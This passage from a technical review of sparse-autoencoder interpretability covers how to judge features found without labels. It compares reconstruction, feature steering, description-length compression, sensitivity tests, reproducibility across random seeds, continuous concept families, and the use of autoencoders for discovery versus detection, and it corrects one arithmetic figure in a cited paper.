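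Population averaging starts with a word and looks for matching activity, which reverses Chase and Simon's order. In this respect it is more like a linear probe. Wu and colleagues also use human labels after unsupervised chunk discovery, when they interpret the chunks by correlating them with parts of speech.

### Rebuilding activations and changing features

Researchers who find units without labels still need to test whether those units are the right ones. They can't use coverage, because measuring it requires a catalogue of concepts. Schut and colleagues tested whether the concepts they found could be taught, and researchers working on autoencoders have several other options.

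The usual test of an autoencoder's features is how well they rebuild the model's activations. This test favors features that are common or have large activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, most autoencoders recovered few of the features, almost all of them common, and even the best design recovered only 43%. On the language model Gemma 2, an autoencoder whose directions stayed fixed at random values still explained 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for a fully trained one.

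Researchers can also change a feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. This test favours features that give control over the output. Korznikov and colleagues used a benchmark that copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72, and autoencoders whose directions had to stay near their random starting values scored 0.73.

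This benchmark also uses labels, because a fitting procedure uses known attributes, such as a city's country, to select the features to copy. It measures whether an edit succeeds, not whether someone who understood the feature could have predicted the edit's effect. Lin and colleagues came closer to testing such a prediction in chess when they made their network treat h7 as defended and the checkmate there became less likely. A general test would need many such predictions, all made before the edits.

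### Describing activations in fewer bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, judge an autoencoder by how briefly it can describe a network's activations to someone who already has the dictionary. If L features are active out of D, and each value takes B bits, the description needs at most about

L × (B + log₂ D) bits,

because the receiver has to know which features are active as well as their values. The table applies this to GPT-2, with seven bits per value.

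| Description of one token's activations | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 65 of 25,000 features active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| All 768 activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One dictionary entry for every possible 128-token passage | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied 7 by 1,999 where their formula adds them. The autoencoder's description is still the shortest, but by a smaller margin than they report. It is also the only one of the three that loses information, since it explains only 93% of the variation.

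Description length rewards regularities that many inputs share, and it gives a rule for when a group deserves its own feature. Suppose a white king on g1 and a white rook on f1 each occur in half of all chess positions. A yes-or-no feature that is active in a share p of positions costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Separate features for the king and the rook take 1 bit each. The alternative is to use three features: one for both pieces together, one for the king alone and one for the rook alone. If the pieces occur independently, each of these three is active in a quarter of positions, and together they take 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 bits, so the separate features are better. If the pieces always occur together, the combined feature takes 1 bit, while the separate ones still take 2. A method that only minimised the number of active features would use the combined feature in both cases.

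This is a sensible way to decide which combinations to treat as chunks. But the shortest description depends on how often the pieces occur together, so it may group pieces that the network processes separately.

A test that uses no list of human concepts can still depend on human ideas of similarity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling those that activated a feature, then checked whether the new passages activated it too. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages. Human judges confirmed that passages that failed to activate a feature usually resembled the originals. The test exposes features that are less general than they look, but a feature that tracked a machine concept would also fail if the language model copied the wrong aspect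 of its examples.

### Different features from the same data

If an autoencoder discovers a model's own units, a second training run should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. They matched the features of one autoencoder with those of the other to make the total similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it and its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both for the directions that detect the feature and for those that rebuild the activations. For Pythia, a small language model, 42% of features were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

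Many of the unshared features had descriptions that predicted their activations well, so they were not all noise. One run can therefore miss features that a person would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to see which features recur across runs. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, though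 the unstable ones were also active less often. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, features could still receive high scores for their descriptions, but the stable features largely disappeared, so agreement between runs revealed a problem that the descriptions would have missed.

High agreement shows that the training procedure finds a feature reliably, but the procedure can also make the same mistake every time. Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design. An older type had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variation, compared with 89% for the main design. Shared starting weights can raise agreement artificially, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one earlier method to this.

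Autoencoders from different runs also have more in common than a comparison of single features reveals. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs tend to lie in the same limited part of the activation space, even when their individual directions differ. Similarly, any location on a map can be described using north and east, or using north-east and north-west. To test this explanation, they created artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all of the instability in real models.

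### Continuous families

Some representations may have no natural boundaries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents days, colours, temperatures and years. The activations for days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a curved surface on which similar colours are close together. When they moved the activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the positions in between also affect the model's behaviour.

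An autoencoder could represent such a family with a few directions that together span the curve, or with many features that each cover a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found an untidy mixture of the two in all five autoencoder designs they tested. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders had some features that were active on every tenth year, apparently tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

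This would explain some of the disagreement between runs. For example, if a model represents the time of day as a circle, one autoencoder might divide it at midnight, 6 am, noon and 6 pm, and another at 3 am, 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm. Both divisions are equally good, but their features don't match because the boundaries come from the autoencoders, not the model. Russian and English similarly divide the same blues differently.

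To find such families without labels, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active together. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. They fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active, and Jᵢⱼ for how strongly two features occur together or exclude each other. Groups with strong links, positive or negative, are candidates for a family. The method recovered the families for temperature and colour, along with one for political bias, and found a new one that seems to track measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues consider it a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

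Searching without a list of human concepts therefore isn't enough to reveal a model's own units. The units found still depend on the method, the dictionary size and sometimes the random seed, and the model may not have separate units at all.

### Finding concepts or acting on them

An imperfect dictionary can still be useful for discovery. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are better at finding unknown concepts than at acting on ones researchers have already chosen. Their evidence on known concepts comes mainly from two large evaluations. In one, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the original activations on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. In the other, simpler methods were better than autoencoders at detecting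 500 concepts. Prompting a model to mention a concept also worked better than increasing the matching autoencoder feature.

Peng and colleagues explain the poor detection by noting that the autoencoder computes its features from the model's activations, so the features can't contain more information about an input than the activations do. A researcher who knows what to look for can therefore train a probe directly on the activations.

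Their evidence for discovery includes a study of what makes people engage with news headlines. The researchers selected autoencoder features that predicted engagement, had a language model describe them, and treated the descriptions as hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from methods without an autoencoder, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, Anthropic studied how a language model adds 36 and 59, and found one feature for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50 and another for answers ending in 5, which together lead to 95. Few researchers would have listed the first feature as an arithmetical concept in advance.

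Unstable features do less harm when researchers use them only to generate hypotheses. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that a certain topic attracts readers, they can label headlines for that topic and test the hypothesis without the autoencoder. Another run might lead to different hypotheses, so the search is incomplete, but each hypothesis still gets a fair test. Researchers have no such safeguard when they use a feature as a detector and it misses half the cases.

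The argument compares different tasks from different studies, so it doesn't show that success or failure depended on whether a concept was known beforehand. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge newer, more positive results on known concepts. They call a concept "unknown" when the researcher couldn't say in advance that it would answer the question, so it may still be a familiar concept, such as surprise. A language model has to describe each selected feature in existing words, so a feature that no short phrase fits would probably be lost at that step.
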